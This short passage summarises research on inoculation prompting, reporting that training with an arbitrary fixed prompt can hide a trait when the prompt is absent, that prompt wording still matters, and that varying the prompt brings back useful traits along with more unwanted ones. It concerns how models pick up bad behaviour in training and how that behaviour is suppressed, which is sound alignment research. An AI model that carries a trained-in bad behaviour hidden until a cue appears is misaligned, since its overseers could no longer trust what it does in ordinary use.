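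In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, so some of inoculation's apparent success doesn't come from permission. The prompt's content still matters, though, as Tan and colleagues found that a similar prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. Varying the prompt is one way to stop a model from tying what it learns to one wording. When Riché and Warncke rephrased the inoculation prompt many ways during training, the useful traits reappeared in ordinary use, but so did more of the unwanted ones.
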